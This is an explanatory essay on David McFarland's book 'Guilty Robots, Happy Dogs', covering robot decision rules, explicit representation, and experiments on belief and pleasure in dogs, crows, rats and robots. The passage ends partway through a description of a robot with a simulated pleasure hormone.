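# David McFarland's "Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs" and the question of minds in animals and machines

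## The book and the watchman robot it starts from

David McFarland's *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs* is about whether animals and robots have minds. McFarland spent most of his career studying animal behaviour at Oxford. Oxford University Press published the book in 2008 with the subtitle *The Question of Alien Minds*, where "alien" means unlike our own. McFarland asks whether a dog can be happy and whether a robot could ever feel guilty. He treats both questions as part of one problem, which is what would have to be true of an animal or a machine, beyond its behaving in the right way, before we could credit it with beliefs, feelings or responsibility.

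By the account of his publisher, Oxford University Press, McFarland became Reader in Animal Behaviour in Oxford's zoology department in 1974. He retired in 2000 and then spent two years as Professor of Biological Robotics at the University of the West of England. His interest in machines was older than that post. He had published *Feedback Mechanisms in Animal Behaviour* in 1971 and edited *The Oxford Companion to Animal Behaviour* in 1981, and in 1993 he and Thomas Bösser brought out *Intelligent Behavior in Animals and Robots*, which applies one theory of decision-making to both. *Artificial Ethology*, which he edited with the roboticist Owen Holland, followed in 2001. (Ethology is the biological study of animal behaviour.)

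The 2008 book has a preface, eight chapters and an epilogue. The preface introduces a humanoid traffic robot and the problem of who is to blame when it makes a mistake. In chapters 1 and 2, McFarland compares the design of much simpler machines with that of animals. Chapter 3 covers the philosophy of interpreting behaviour, and chapters 4 to 6 cover research on topics such as tool use and self-awareness in animals. Chapter 7 is also about philosophy. McFarland returns to blame in chapter 8, and the epilogue is called "The Alien Mind".

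His method is behaviourist, but not in B. F. Skinner's sense. Skinner, a psychologist, wanted to explain an animal's behaviour by its surroundings and its history of reward, without treating inner states as causes. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who reviewed the book in *BioScience*, calls that an ideological straitjacket and groups McFarland with Alan Turing instead. In 1937 Turing described a clerk doing calculations by hand. The clerk's next step depends on the symbols in front of him and on his "state of mind", which Turing defines wholly by its effects, namely what the clerk writes and which state he enters next when he sees a given symbol. McFarland can speak in the same way of an animal's hunger or a robot's low battery. He also draws on economics. Animals and robots have limited time and energy, so one can ask how much of each an activity uses and what it brings in. Bullock, who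 reviewed the book for Times Higher Education (2008), noted the poor reputation of both behaviourism and economics but still thought the combination "surprisingly defensible".

Dennett liked the book overall and found "much food for thought here for both scientists and philosophers". He called McFarland's account of the philosophers, who include Dennett himself, patient and largely accurate, but expected some of them to feel misread. Bullock thought the biological examples kept the book focused and sensed little joy in the philosophical groundwork. Berel Dov Lerner, of Western Galilee College in Israel, recommended the book with more reservations. He complained that its references thin out towards the end of the 1990s and that it omits the advances in brain research made with new imaging methods. He also thought a beginner could find better introductions to the philosophy of mind. The dated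 references are a bigger problem for McFarland's reports of experiments than for his robots, most of which are imaginary. Christine Nicol (2008) of the University of Bristol and Arthur Shostak (2010) of Drexel University also reviewed the book.

### From reflexes to represented goals

McFarland starts with a robot night watchman. It has to identify intruders, call for help and, above all, budget its energy so that it is still running the next night. Dennett likens the approach to Valentino Braitenberg's *Vehicles* (1984), a series of thought experiments in which simple wheeled machines gain abilities one part at a time. McFarland begins with a more capable machine and keeps adding to it, aiming for a robot that has its own values and can answer for its actions. Starting with a machine helps because its builder knows what is inside it. If the watchman does something that looks clever, the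 builder can check whether it required anything mental, which nobody can do with a dog.

Lerner describes the ladder of robot types in McFarland's first chapter. The lowest is the reactive robot, which responds to certain features of its surroundings, such as a watchman that sounds an alarm whenever its heat sensor fires. The next type relies on stigmergy, in which a robot's behaviour follows directly from the effects that earlier behaviour has left in the local environment. Wawerla, in a thesis on robots that must keep themselves supplied with energy, describes a real case in which Holland and Melhuish (1999) gave a group of robots rules such as dropping a carried puck beside any other puck they met. The pucks ended up in clusters, although no robot had a plan for a cluster.

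The upper three types all involve goals. A goal-achieving system changes what it is doing once it reaches the goal. For example, a watchman might wander at random and stop when it happened to touch its charger. A goal-seeking system is designed to move towards the goal, but nothing within it represents the goal. Luc Steels, in collaboration with McFarland, built robots of this type at Brussels. Their charging station stood under a blue light, and Wawerla explains that simple rules added weighted sensor readings to the speeds of the left and right wheels, so that the robot turned towards the light. The highest type is the goal-directed system, in which a representation of the goal guides the behaviour. A watchman of this type might store the charger's position on a map, compare it with its own position and drive to reduce the difference.

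That last step depends on McFarland's distinction between explicit and implicit representation. A representation is explicit, for him, only if the information has a physically identifiable bearer, which he calls the token, and an identifiable user. In the watchman with the map, the token is the piece of memory that holds the coordinates. The user is presumably the steering program, though McFarland's wording ("something, most likely someone") leaves some doubt about whether a program qualifies. The light-following robot has no such token. An engineer who looked for the instruction "get to the charger" would find only weights between sensors and wheels, and the goal is implicit in how those weights work.

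An observer can sometimes tell the two robots apart by watching them. If someone moves the charger and its lamp across the room, the light-follower goes to the new place and the robot with the map drives to the old one. But a third robot could store the instruction "go to the blue light", consult it at every step, and behave exactly like the light-follower. Behaviour therefore rules out some explanations but doesn't always show which one is right, and this becomes the main difficulty when McFarland turns to animals. He also doesn't think that explicit representation amounts to a mind. In an extract on Oxford University Press's blog, he writes that for computer scientists "there is no problem in endowing a robot with explicit representations", but that the rest of mentality troubles them.

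### Choosing between work and the charger

The watchman's energy budget introduces a different scale, autonomy. A robot has energy autonomy if it gets its own fuel, and McFarland's example is the Slugbot, a slug-hunting robot that he helped plan. In *Artificial Autonomy in the Natural World* (1999), he, Kelly, Holland and colleagues proposed robots that would live on farmland, catch slugs and ferment the bodies into biogas to run a generator.

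The University of the West of England's *SlugBot* page shows how far the need to save energy shaped the design. The team's intended fields of winter wheat can hold up to 200 slugs per square metre, but dragging heavy equipment over soft ground uses a great deal of energy. The team therefore planned to leave the fermentation vessel in one place and have light robots carry slugs to it. Each robot had a 1.5-metre arm so that it could search a wide area without driving. Under red light, slugs and stones look bright and leaves look dark. To tell slugs from stones, the software drew a box around each bright patch and measured how much of the box the patch filled. A round stone fills most of its box, while a stretched-out slug fills little. As of May 2001, the prototype could find a plastic slug in the laboratory and almost collect it. Work on the fuel cell had only begun, and the robot had not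 yet powered itself from slugs.

A robot that can refuel still has to decide when to do so. McFarland calls a robot motivationally autonomous if it can determine which of its goals to pursue, for instance whether to keep working or recharge. McFarland and Spier (1997) studied that choice in *Basic cycles, utility and opportunism in self-sufficient robots*. Wawerla describes their robot's life as a cycle of changes in energy and money. While it works, the robot uses energy and earns money for its owner. While it looks for fuel, it uses energy and earns nothing. When it recharges, it gains energy and, in some versions, pays for it out of earlier earnings. The cycle can repeat only if the robot never runs out of energy, and a profitable robot starts each cycle with more money than it had at the start of the last. Wawerla objects that the cycle omits the trip from the charger back to the job,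 which also takes time and energy.

The rule that picks the next activity goes back to a 1976 paper by Richard Sibly and McFarland. They gave each shortage, or deficit, a cost equal to its square, so that a large deficit counts for more than several small ones. Suppose an animal is short of food by an amount *d*, and eating reduces the shortage at a rate *r* × *k*, where *r* is the availability of the food and *k* its accessibility, meaning how fast the animal can take it in. The cost then falls at the rate 2 × *d* × *r* × *k*. The same holds for water, the 2s cancel, and the animal that wants to cut its total cost fastest should pick whichever need has the larger *d* × *r* × *k*. McFarland and Spier merged *r* and *k* into a single "cue", whose strength the robot calculates from its current sensor readings. In Wawerla's account their rule has this form:

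work if (work cue × work deficit) is greater than (energy cue × energy deficit); recharge if it is smaller.

The rule multiplies each cue by its deficit because Sibly and McFarland squared the deficits, a choice Wawerla says they made for purely mathematical reasons. If they had cubed the deficits, the rule would have multiplied each cue by the square of its deficit, and a nearly empty battery would have outweighed a tempting job sooner.

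Suppose, using invented numbers, that the watchman has a work deficit of 0.4, because it is behind with its patrol, and a work cue of 0.5. The product for work is 0.20. Its battery is down to 40 per cent, so its energy deficit is 0.6. If the charger is in plain view and gives a cue of 0.5, the product for energy is 0.30 and the watchman recharges. If the charger is further off and the cue is only 0.3, the product is 0.18 and the watchman goes on patrolling, even though its energy deficit is still 0.6.

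When the charger is out of sight, the energy cue is zero, so the product is zero however empty the battery is, and the watchman patrols until it runs flat. Spier's remedy was an "ambient cue", a minimum value that stands for the likelihood that there is a charger somewhere. Whoever sets this value in effect decides how much charge the robot keeps in reserve. With an ambient cue of 0.1, the energy product can never rise above 0.1, and the watchman still runs flat unless its work deficit shrinks in the meantime. With 0.25, it sets off to look for the charger once the energy deficit passes 0.8, when a fifth of the charge is left.

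Spier and McFarland also compared the rule in simulation with four others. They reported that only one did better, and only in one type of environment. That rival went for the resource that was easiest to consume, or for the nearest one if the easiest was out of view. Wawerla, reading the same graphs, thought the rival about as good as Spier and McFarland's rule overall, and was struck by how well a robot could do by consuming whatever was closest. *Optimal Robot Recharging Strategies For Time Discounted Labour* (Wawerla and Vaughan, 2008) makes a more basic criticism. The rule does not look ahead, so it ignores the time and energy needed to switch between activities. A watchman whose two products are nearly equal may abandon its patrol for a brief top-up and have to travel both ways.

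McFarland's larger argument depends less on whether the rule is the best available than on how little it needs. The deficits and cues are numbers in the robot's memory, so they are good candidates for explicit representations. The total cost that the rule reduces appears nowhere in the program. An observer could truthfully say that the watchman keeps its costs down, but no part of the watchman contains that aim. In *Utility and rational decision-making*, Wahde (2007) writes that rational behaviour does not require rational thought, and gives a living parallel to the watchman in *Stentor*, a single-celled animal with no nervous system. When a noxious substance reaches it, *Stentor* can turn away, reverse the beating of its hairs, contract, or let go of its rock, and it tends to try the less costly responses first. A model reproduces this fairly well by giving each response a score that rises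 with the irritation and decays over time, then selecting the response with the highest score.

### Robots that have to pay for themselves

McFarland expects animals and robots to budget in similar ways because both are selected for economy. Natural selection removes animals that waste energy, and the market removes robots that cost more than they earn. Several times he describes a possible robot and then rejects it because nobody would buy it. Unlike animals, robots do not reproduce, so they depend on people to make more of them. McFarland answers that many domestic animals also breed with human help and that parasites depend just as heavily on their hosts.

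McFarland had already made the comparison in his 1993 book with Bösser, and Benedict St Johnston, a roboticist at Edinburgh, rejected it. In *Tin men in pinnies* (1995), a review for *Times Higher Education*, he wrote that "this analogy takes us nowhere", and wondered whether it was a veiled insult to roboticists for relying on trial and error. McFarland and Bösser had specified a robot to wash dishes and clean floors and windows, but their theory only divided its time among those jobs and recharging. It didn't explain how a machine of the day could tell a dirty plate from a clean one. He also complained that the book supported its theory with no behaviour from a real robot. But Dennett, reviewing the later book, thought the market setting "particularly bracing", because asking whether a feature is worth the resources it uses often reveals why an animal or robot has it.

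St Johnston wanted help in building a robot, and he was largely right to complain, since knowing that a dishwashing robot must be economical does not help anyone build one that can recognise a plate. Dennett wanted to understand why finished designs are as they are, and the comparison helps somewhat with that. In 1997 McFarland and Spier partly answered St Johnston's complaint by running their rule on real robots.

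A harder problem for the analogy is that an owner and natural selection may favour different outcomes. Wawerla and Vaughan point out that a robot's owner cares about the value of the work and not about how long the robot lasts. They calculate that a robot should normally work until it has just enough energy to reach the charger. If the work loses value quickly with delay, as in a rescue, and the value of all its future work is small enough, the robot should use all its energy on the job and never recharge. A watchman that always put its own survival first would then be a bad purchase. Some animals also give up survival for another end. Pacific salmon die after a single spawning, because selection favours offspring over long life. The analogy survives if one compares offspring with the returns to the owner that the market favours, but the robot's survival then matters only as far as it increases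 those returns.

Watchman robots are now on sale. Fortune (2026) reports that robot dogs patrol data centres, some the size of several football fields. One of these robots, Spot, costs between $175,000 and $300,000, and its maker estimates that it will recover its price within two years. That would require it to save its owner between $87,500 and $150,000 a year, before running costs. The estimate is the seller's own, but recovering its price is the test that McFarland said a robot would have to pass.

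McFarland drew a stronger conclusion from the same reasoning. Each animal fits a particular niche, and he thought each robot must too: "there will never be successful generalized robots" (p. 30). This prediction has not held up for software. A single AI model in 2026 can draft a contract, write a program and work through a proof with only a change of request. But McFarland was thinking of machines with bodies, which have to carry their own energy and are burdened by every extra part. The evidence on those is more mixed. According to Fortune, customers want Spot for inspecting equipment, mapping sites and monitoring construction as well as for guarding, so it has more uses than a watchman but is far from able to do any task. In 2025 Google DeepMind and the company Physical Intelligence each presented a single trained model that could control robots through many household and handling tasks.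 These models are evidence against McFarland's "never". Whether such robots are successful in his sense depends on whether buyers recover what they pay, which a demonstration cannot show.

McFarland's prediction rules nothing out if a niche can be as wide as everything people do, because any robot that sells would then have one. This is the problem with defending him by saying that a general-purpose robot has a niche in the places and jobs that people have arranged for human bodies. The defense does resemble his own view of human beings as a species designed for human activities in human environments.

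## The sheepdog robot, the dog Border and the evidence for belief

Unlike the watchman, which works alone, McFarland's sheepdog robot works with a person, and he counts cooperation among the kinds of behaviour that would make us suspect a mind. In the extract on OUPblog, he imagines a robot that rounds up sheep, or ducks, without minute-to-minute guidance. The handler can only urge it to go faster or slower. The robot's overriding priority is to keep the flock together. If it moves too fast, the slower animals fall behind and the flock breaks up. If it moves too slowly, the flock loses momentum and may head off in a new direction. McFarland calls this robot type-I. It is an automaton, so its design and present state determine everything it does.

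One day a sheep is lame. The robot slows down for it, but the sheep still struggles to keep up, and the handler would rather leave it out of the flock. The only way to do that is to order the robot to speed up, which its programming should prevent. After the first order, the robot speeds up very slightly and slows down again. After the second, it doesn't respond at first, then suddenly speeds up a lot, leaves the lame sheep behind and rounds up the others. When the handler asks the designer why the robot broke its main rule, the designer says that this was a type-II robot, the same as type-I but "a bit more intelligent".

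McFarland compares this with his own terrier, Border. When she wants water, food, a cuddle or to go out, she gives a special yip and stares at him. If she hears someone arriving, she comes to him instead of going to the door and trying to get out. It looks odd for Border to turn away from the door she wants to get through, or for the robot to split the flock it is supposed to keep together, unless we assume that each has a belief about the person involved. So it is tempting to say that Border believes McFarland will open the door and that the robot believes its handler wants the lame sheep left behind. With a robot, we can check by asking the designer, and with a child we can rely on language, but with a dog we can do neither.

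The designer would have to tell us more than McFarland's does, though. Suppose type-II has an extra rule that makes it speed up whenever the handler gives that order twice within a minute, even if a sheep drops out. The lame sheep drops out because it is the slowest, and nothing in the program concerns what the handler wants. Or suppose the program keeps a list of the sheep, works out which one's removal would explain the orders, stores the entry "handler wants number 7 left out" and plans a path around the rest. Both programs fit the story. To tell them apart without looking inside, the handler could give the order twice within a minute on a day when every sheep is healthy. The robot with the extra rule would speed up and lose the slowest sheep, while the robot with the list would find no sheep to leave out.

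### Two standards for having a belief

McFarland calls the two sides of the disagreement over such cases functionalist and realist, using both philosophical terms in a slightly unorthodox way. A functionalist may credit an agent with beliefs that are only implicit in its design and working. A realist credits an agent with a belief only if the belief is "in principle identifiable outside the role that it plays in the system" (p. 69).

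Dennett considers his view functionalist. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he examined systems whose behaviour we can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. We take what he calls the intentional stance towards the sheepdog robot when we ignore its circuits, assume that its program is rational, and ask what it would do given what it ought to believe and want. If the predictions work, the robot is an intentional system. Stich's *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes Dennett's view that whether they work is "settled pragmatically", without asking whether the object really has beliefs. Both sheepdog robots easily qualify as intentional systems, since we can say, for example, that type-I slows down because it wants to keep the flock together and believes that the flock is about to break up.

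A thermostat passes too, which worried the philosopher Jonathan Bennett. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, he sets a stricter test for attributing beliefs. He describes an animal that seeks food in many different ways, set off by different sensory inputs. A physiologist would probably find nothing common to these episodes that is absent from other behaviour. If we say that the animal wants food and has beliefs about where to find it, we see what the episodes have in common and can make predictions that we otherwise could not. Type-I seems to fail this test, because a single mechanism that matches its speed to the flock accounts for everything it does. Type-II would pass if it also left the lame sheep behind when the handler pointed at the sheep or held a gate shut against it, but one episode with one kind of order cannot show that it would.

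The realist judges whether a robot has beliefs by what is inside it. In McFarland's account of this view, a belief has to be an explicit representation, with a token and a user, and "not simply part of a procedure" (p. 77). The program with the list has a token in its entry about number 7, but the program with the extra rule has none, so the realist would deny that it believes anything about the handler's wishes. Although Type-I is an automaton, it may have explicit beliefs of its own, for example about where each sheep is, if it steers by a stored map. The realist cannot yet say whether Border has beliefs. McFarland supposes only that a dog "might have brain states that are identifiable as beliefs", in a line quoted by Nicol (2008) in the *Book Reviews* of *Animal Welfare*.

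McFarland himself sets a similar condition for cognition, which he says requires the "manipulation of explicit representations" (p. 87). The program with the list does something cognitive when it combines the handler's orders with what it has stored about each sheep. The program with the extra rule leaves the same sheep behind without any cognition about what the handler wants.

A competent programmer could write the list, so McFarland doesn't treat explicit representation as enough for a mind. Lerner (2009), in *Philosophy in Review*, reports McFarland's rule of thumb from the end of his third chapter, that to have a mind, an animal or robot "must have intentionality (including rationality) and subjectivity" (p. 95). Intentionality is the property of being about something, as the entry for number 7 is about a sheep. Subjectivity means, roughly, having experiences and knowing that one has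 them. Nothing in the story suggests that type-II has subjectivity, however clever its program is.

### Border's stare

Researchers have studied behaviour like Border's, which they call "showing". *Effect of shared information and owner behavior on showing in dogs* describes the first experiment on it, by Miklósi and colleagues. A dog watched someone hide food or a toy out of its reach, and then its owner, who did not know the hiding place, came in and tried to find it with the dog's help. In other trials the dog was alone with the hidden object, or with the owner and nothing hidden. Dogs looked back and forth between the owner and the hiding place when the owner and a hidden object were both present, so the looking was more than excitement about the food or pleasure at seeing the owner.

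Habit could still explain much of this. *Showing—intentional communication—in dogs* (2025) notes that dogs meet several of the usual criteria for intentional communication: they signal when they have an audience, take account of which way the person is facing, try to get attention and persist. But they do not elaborate, that is, switch to a different signal when one fails. The study therefore raises the possibility that conditioning drives the behaviour. Border may have learned that yipping and staring get the door opened.

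*Disentangling help-seeking and giving up* (2022) has evidence against the simplest version of that explanation, which is that dogs look at the person who has rewarded them most over their lives. When dogs could not open a box, they looked mostly at their owner. When they wanted to play with a toy, they turned more to whoever had last handled their reward, even if that was the experimenter. Lifetime rewards alone should have led them to favour the same person both times, so they seem to treat a request for help differently from an invitation to play.

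Border could believe that McFarland will open the door without believing anything about what he thinks or sees. An animal can predict what people do from their posture and the direction of their eyes. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* (2024) tested whether dogs would go beyond such cues and use what they had learned about seeing through a barrier to work out what someone else could see, and found that they did not. This counts against explaining Border's stare by saying that she has a theory of McFarland's mind, but not against saying that she believes he will open the door.

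McFarland, as Nicol explains, distinguishes between attributing a mental state and ascribing one. We "attribute" a mental state to an animal when we describe it as behaving as if it had one, and "ascribe" the state only when we have good reasons to think it really has one. He applies the distinction to teaching as well. An animal that helps its young to learn may behave as if it wanted them to succeed, but he thinks this entitles us only to attribute the wish. Biologists can often study teaching without settling whether the animal has that wish. *The cultural evolution of teaching* (2023) explains that they tend to define teaching by its effect: a knowledgeable animal changes its behaviour around a naive one, to its own disadvantage or without immediate benefit, and the naive one learns more easily as a result. Many psychologists also require an intention to help, so for them, whether any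 teaching took place depends on the question McFarland leaves open.

### Rats, robots and a bent wire

Some experiments seem to give the good reasons that McFarland asks for. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson trained rats to work for a food. After the food lost its value for them in a separate setting, the rats were unwilling to work for it. A mere habit of working in a certain place should have persisted, since nothing bad had ever followed the work itself. Dickinson concluded that the rats knew what their work produced and used that knowledge. Nicol warns that readers who share this view will be shocked by the figures on page 85 of McFarland's book, which show robots behaving in much the same way. McFarland states that the robots did this through purely procedural learning.

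McFarland does not describe how the robots worked but cites two publications in the endnotes, one of which is probably Spier and McFarland's *Learning to do without Cognition*. If he is right about the robots, Dickinson's result does not prove that rats have explicit knowledge, though they may still have it. But this depends on whether the robots' knowledge was in fact procedural. A robot that stored a value for each food and looked it up before acting would have something very like a token and a user, and a reader of the book alone cannot tell whether these robots worked that way.

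Tool-making looks harder to explain away. In Times Higher Education, Bullock praises McFarland's careful use of research on New Caledonian crows. The most famous result of that research came from a captive female called Betty. *Shaping of Hooks in New Caledonian Crows* (2002), by Weir, Chappell and Kacelnik, describes an experiment to test whether two crows would choose a hooked wire over a straight one to lift a small bucket of food out of a vertical pipe. On the fifth trial the male took the hooked wire away, and Betty bent the straight one into a hook and got the food.

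The researchers then ran new trials with only a straight piece of garden wire, 90 millimetres long, laid on top of the tube. A trial was valid if one of the birds got the food, and invalid if a bird dropped the wire irretrievably into the tube. There were ten valid trials and seven invalid ones. In the valid trials, Betty bent the wire and got the food nine times, and the male got it once with the wire straight. Betty usually tried the straight wire first, for about 15 seconds. She then wedged one end in sticky tape or held it in her feet, and pulled the other end sideways with her beak. She had used ready-made hooks before, but had never seen anyone bend one, and her only experience with flexible material was an hour with pipe cleaners a year earlier.

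A functionalist can say that Betty wanted the food and believed that a hook would lift the bucket. This fits what she did, and we would have expected her to try something else when the straight wire failed. But it does not explain how she got from the failure to the hook. A representation of a hook may have guided her beak, or failure with a straight tool may have set off a bending routine that crows have anyway.

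Evidence that Betty's bending was a routine appeared after McFarland's book. *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows* (Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which 18 wild-caught crows made 85 hooked tools from plant stems, and 10 of the birds bent the shafts. Most held the stick underfoot and pulled. One wedged it upright in a hole and pulled the shaft sideways, as Betty had done with her wire. Betty was also caught in the wild, as a juvenile, so she may have been doing to wire what her species does to twigs. Rutz and colleagues do not rule out that she understood the problem, but they point out that the original experiment lacked a simple control, a task in which straight wire would have worked. If Betty had bent the wire anyway, there would have been no need to explain her bending by a belief about hooks.

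Some evidence supports Betty. *A New Caledonian crow (Corvus moneduloides) creatively re-designs tools* (2006) reports three further experiments with aluminium strips. She had to bend some strips and straighten others, so repeating one pattern of movement would not have been enough. Rutz and colleagues reply that she developed these techniques over many trials. Children's results make the test look even less decisive. According to *Can hook-bending be let off the hook?*, children up to the age of five fail the task, and most do not succeed until eight. Five-year-olds have plenty of beliefs and can tell you about them, so failing to bend a wire is not evidence of lacking beliefs.

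Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019), in *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, came closer to the evidence a realist wants. They put the parts of a problem on different sides of a wooden screen, so that a crow could see only one at a time. In one version the bird began with a stick, which it had to use to get a stone out of a tube. It then had to ignore a second stick in another compartment and drop the stone onto a platform to release some meat. Of 11 crows given this version first, four quickly reached the standard of 16 correct trials out of 20, and another four reached it within 43 trials. In the 2018 tests, a trial counted as an error if the crow picked up the tool and then inspected a compartment without acting, so the bird had to choose before setting out.

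In the last experiment, both compartments held a stone, but a crow with a stick could extract only the one in the tube. The birds had never had to choose by the type of apparatus before. All three that took part passed within 20 trials, with scores of 18, 17 and 16. When they started with a stone instead, none passed within 20 trials and only one passed within 60.

The light-following robot from McFarland's first chapter would fail behind that screen, because it responds only to what its sensors are detecting. The crows must have retained information about the hidden objects. When the last experiment changed what they had to attend to, they coped with one form of it at once, which suggests that their long training had not simply taught them which way to turn after each sight. The results are good evidence for explicit representation in McFarland's sense, although nobody has found the token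 in a crow's brain, and Gruber and colleagues say that the nature of the representations is still unclear. The results are not evidence either way about whether the crows experience anything.

### Is the bar too high?

Dennett remarks that McFarland's definition of cognition is demanding and departs from standard usage, though he thinks following the definition may be best. Under it, hand-eye coordination might not count as cognitive, and neither might finding one's way home without a map, whether on paper or in the head. Most people would find this strange. *Belief and representation in nonhuman animals*, which the philosopher Kristin Andrews co-wrote, starts from how people ordinarily talk, as when they say that the cat meows at the door because she wants to be let in. Andrews has argued that a science of animal minds needs explanations of this form.

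The best reason to keep McFarland's definition is that it marks a useful distinction that ordinary talk misses. Two dogs might both get home from the woods every evening, one by following its own scent back and the other by remembering where the house is. We would say that both know the way, but if heavy rain washes out the scent, only the second gets home. If "cognitive" covers both dogs, we need another word for what the second one has, which is what Gruber and colleagues were looking for in their crows.

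It is less clear that the bar is high. A digital thermostat stores the number 65 in its memory, and its control program compares the number with the measured temperature and switches on the heating if the room is colder. The number has a physical bearer, and the program uses and manipulates it, so by McFarland's definition the thermostat seems to be engaged in cognition. He could avoid this by insisting that the user of a representation be a someone. But then we would have to know that an agent is a someone before we could credit it with an explicit belief, and engineers could not supply robots with explicit representations as easily as he says they can. The more generous reading, on which the user need not be a someone, fits the rest of what he writes about robots. But it makes explicit representation easy to achieve, so his rule of thumb then depends mostly on subjectivity.

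## Happy dogs and the trading of pain against pleasure

McFarland defines subjective experience as follows: "The agent is the recipient of experience, and knows it" (p. 94). Dennett uses sleep to show how much "and knows it" excludes. People shift position in their sleep when the old one starts to hurt. This looks like a response to pain, but a sleeper doesn't know of any pain, so the movement doesn't demonstrate subjective experience in McFarland's sense. A fish's frantic squirming isn't clear evidence of it either. McFarland concludes only that we cannot yet tell whether fish and dogs feel anything.

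The requirement of knowing makes it awkward to find out whether a dog is happy. A dog lying in the sun might enjoy the warmth without being aware that it does. By McFarland's definition it would lack subjective experience, but most people would call it happy, and anyone who cared about its welfare would leave it in the sun. The first half of the definition therefore matters more for happiness. One place to look for evidence of it is how animals trade pain against pleasure. Lerner, in *Philosophy in Review*, was particularly intrigued by the idea that such choices might reveal subjective experience.

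### Two explanations of the same choice

Suppose a dog is eating scraps in a cold yard and can go indoors whenever it likes. On what McFarland calls the hedonic view, the pleasure of eating and the displeasure of the cold "are combined in some way" (p. 123), and the dog does whatever gives the best result. On the automaton view, the dog adjusts its behaviour automatically, and evolution has tuned it to strike the best compromise between food and warmth. McFarland says the fundamental difference is that the quantity maximised is explicit in the hedonic view and implicit in the automaton view.

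An invented example shows why it is hard to tell which view is right. After *t* minutes in the yard, eating adds pleasure at the rate 10 − *t*, which falls as the dog fills up, and the cold takes pleasure away at the rate *t*. The total is 10*t* − *t*², which comes to 24 after four minutes, 25 after five and 24 after six. A dog that maximises this total goes indoors after five minutes. An automaton could have a hunger signal of strength 10 − *t*, a cold signal of strength *t*, and a rule that sends it indoors once the cold signal is as strong as the hunger signal. It would also go in after five minutes, although nothing inside it represents the total. Colder weather or better scraps would change the behaviour of the dog and the automaton by the same amount, provided that the automaton's signals still matched the rates at which the dog gains and loses pleasure.

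If a dog crossed an icy patch with no food on it to reach a bigger meal, that would rule out only this particular automaton. The automaton would turn back halfway, when the cold signal overrode its approach to the food, while a dog that could foresee that the meal would outweigh the cold would keep going. But an engineer could add a rule that suppresses the cold signal whenever the dog smells meat, and natural selection could do the same.

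The hedonic view also claims both that the animal represents the total and that it feels the total. A robot could calculate 10*t* − *t*², store the answer and use it to decide when to go in. The robot would represent the total explicitly, with a token and a user, but we would have no reason to think that it felt anything.

### Paying people to hurt

The physiologist Michel Cabanac, the main defender of the hedonic view in this debate, built partly on McFarland's work. He drew the idea that competing needs require a common currency from McFarland and Sibly's 1975 discussion of how such needs come to control an animal's behaviour. In *Pleasure the common currency* (1992), he proposed that this currency is pleasure, which experimenters can measure by an animal's choices or by people's ratings, and that both animals and people settle conflicts between motives simply by maximising it.

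A common currency doesn't have to be pleasure, though. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* defines it as a single scale on which an agent can represent how good or bad each option is. Habits and fixed rules for particular situations don't need such a scale, but the watchman robot's rule for choosing between work and the charger comes close to using one. So even good evidence that an animal weighs its options on one scale would leave open whether it feels anything.

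Cabanac could ask people about their feelings directly. In *Money versus pain*, Cabanac (1986) paid ten healthy men to sit against a wall without a seat, which soon makes the thighs hurt. Each man did this in six sessions, five of which paid 0.2, 0.5, 1.25, 3.125 or 7.8125 French francs for every 20 seconds, while the other paid a lump sum. The men reported pain after an average of 15 seconds, and their pain ratings then rose linearly with time.

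They held out longer for more money, but the time rose only with the logarithm of the pay. Each rate was two and a half times the one before, and each increase added roughly the same amount of sitting time. Raising the pay by 0.3 francs, from 0.2 to 0.5, had about the same effect as raising it by almost 4.7 francs, from 3.125 to 7.8125. Cabanac concluded that money lost some of its usefulness when set against pain. In another of his experiments, people paid for sandwiches, some of which they found tastier than others.

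McFarland doesn't doubt that the men's legs hurt, but he objects that the pain may not have determined when they stood up. He thinks a subliminal process could take the place of a "conscious motive", so it isn't clear that trade-offs with money "necessarily involve a conscious mental component" (p. 128). Tired muscles could have separately caused the rising pain ratings and the decision to stop. The ratings and the decision would then be correlated even if the pain had no effect on the decision. Testing the men with a painkiller would not settle the question, because a drug that dulls the pain also changes the nerve signals that an unconscious process would use.

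This objection is fair, but it weakens McFarland's own contrast between the hedonic and automaton views. If a subliminal process can weigh money against pain, it may well do so by explicitly representing what each is worth. The quantity maximised would then be explicit, as in the hedonic view, but unfelt, as in the automaton view. Dennett asks whether the two views are as distinct as they appear, and this case is a good reason to doubt that they are.

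### Rats that had to learn what they liked

Rats can't rate their pleasures, but their choices can give some indication of how they value rewards. In an experiment that Nicol's review in *Animal Welfare* lists among its references, Dickinson and Dawson (1989) trained hungry rats to perform two actions, one for food pellets and the other for sugar water. Later they made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and let them perform either action without reward. The thirsty rats favoured the action that had earned sugar water only if they had already had the chance to drink it while thirsty. Dickinson and Dawson called this incentive learning, because the rats had to learn what the sugar water was worth to them in their new state.

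The watchman robot would behave differently because its deficits enter directly into its rule. A new shortage of water would immediately strengthen its tendency to seek water. The result is therefore evidence against explaining the rat as an automaton whose needs act directly on its behaviour. A defender of the hedonic view can say that a rat has to learn how good sugar water tastes when it is thirsty, and that the pleasure then sets the value.

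The results fit another kind of automaton equally well, a robot that keeps a table of foods and drinks with one value for each when it is hungry and another when it is thirsty. The robot corrects a value only when it consumes the item in that state, so it would ignore the sugar water until it had drunk some while thirsty. Its table would be explicit in McFarland's sense, so the experiment gives some support to the claim that rats represent the value of what they work for. The experiment does not show whether the rat feels that value or merely stores it.

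### A robot with a pleasure hormone

Lewis and Cañamero (2016), in *Hedonic quality or reward?*, gave a small humanoid robot, Nao, something they called pleasure. They used a problem that Spier and McFarland had studied, in which a robot must keep itself supplied with two resources. Nao walked around an arena two metres square, "eating" from red balls and "drinking" from green ones. Its food and water deficits rose steadily, and it "died" if either reached 100. Both deficits started at 20, so if it found nothing it would "die" after 3 minutes and 20 seconds.

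The robot calculated the strength of each motivation like this:

motivation = deficit + (deficit × *a* × cue).

The cue depends on how large the nearest ball of the right colour looks. If no ball is in view, the cue is zero but the deficit still counts, so this robot avoids the watchman's problem of ignoring a charger it can't see. Pleasure enters through *a*, which controls how much the sight of a resource matters. In one version, *a* was a hundredth of the level of a simulated hormone. The robot released the hormone when its situation began to improve, for example when it started to eat and a growing deficit began to shrink. A bite typically raised the level from 10 to about 26, and half of the increase was gone after 3.3 seconds.

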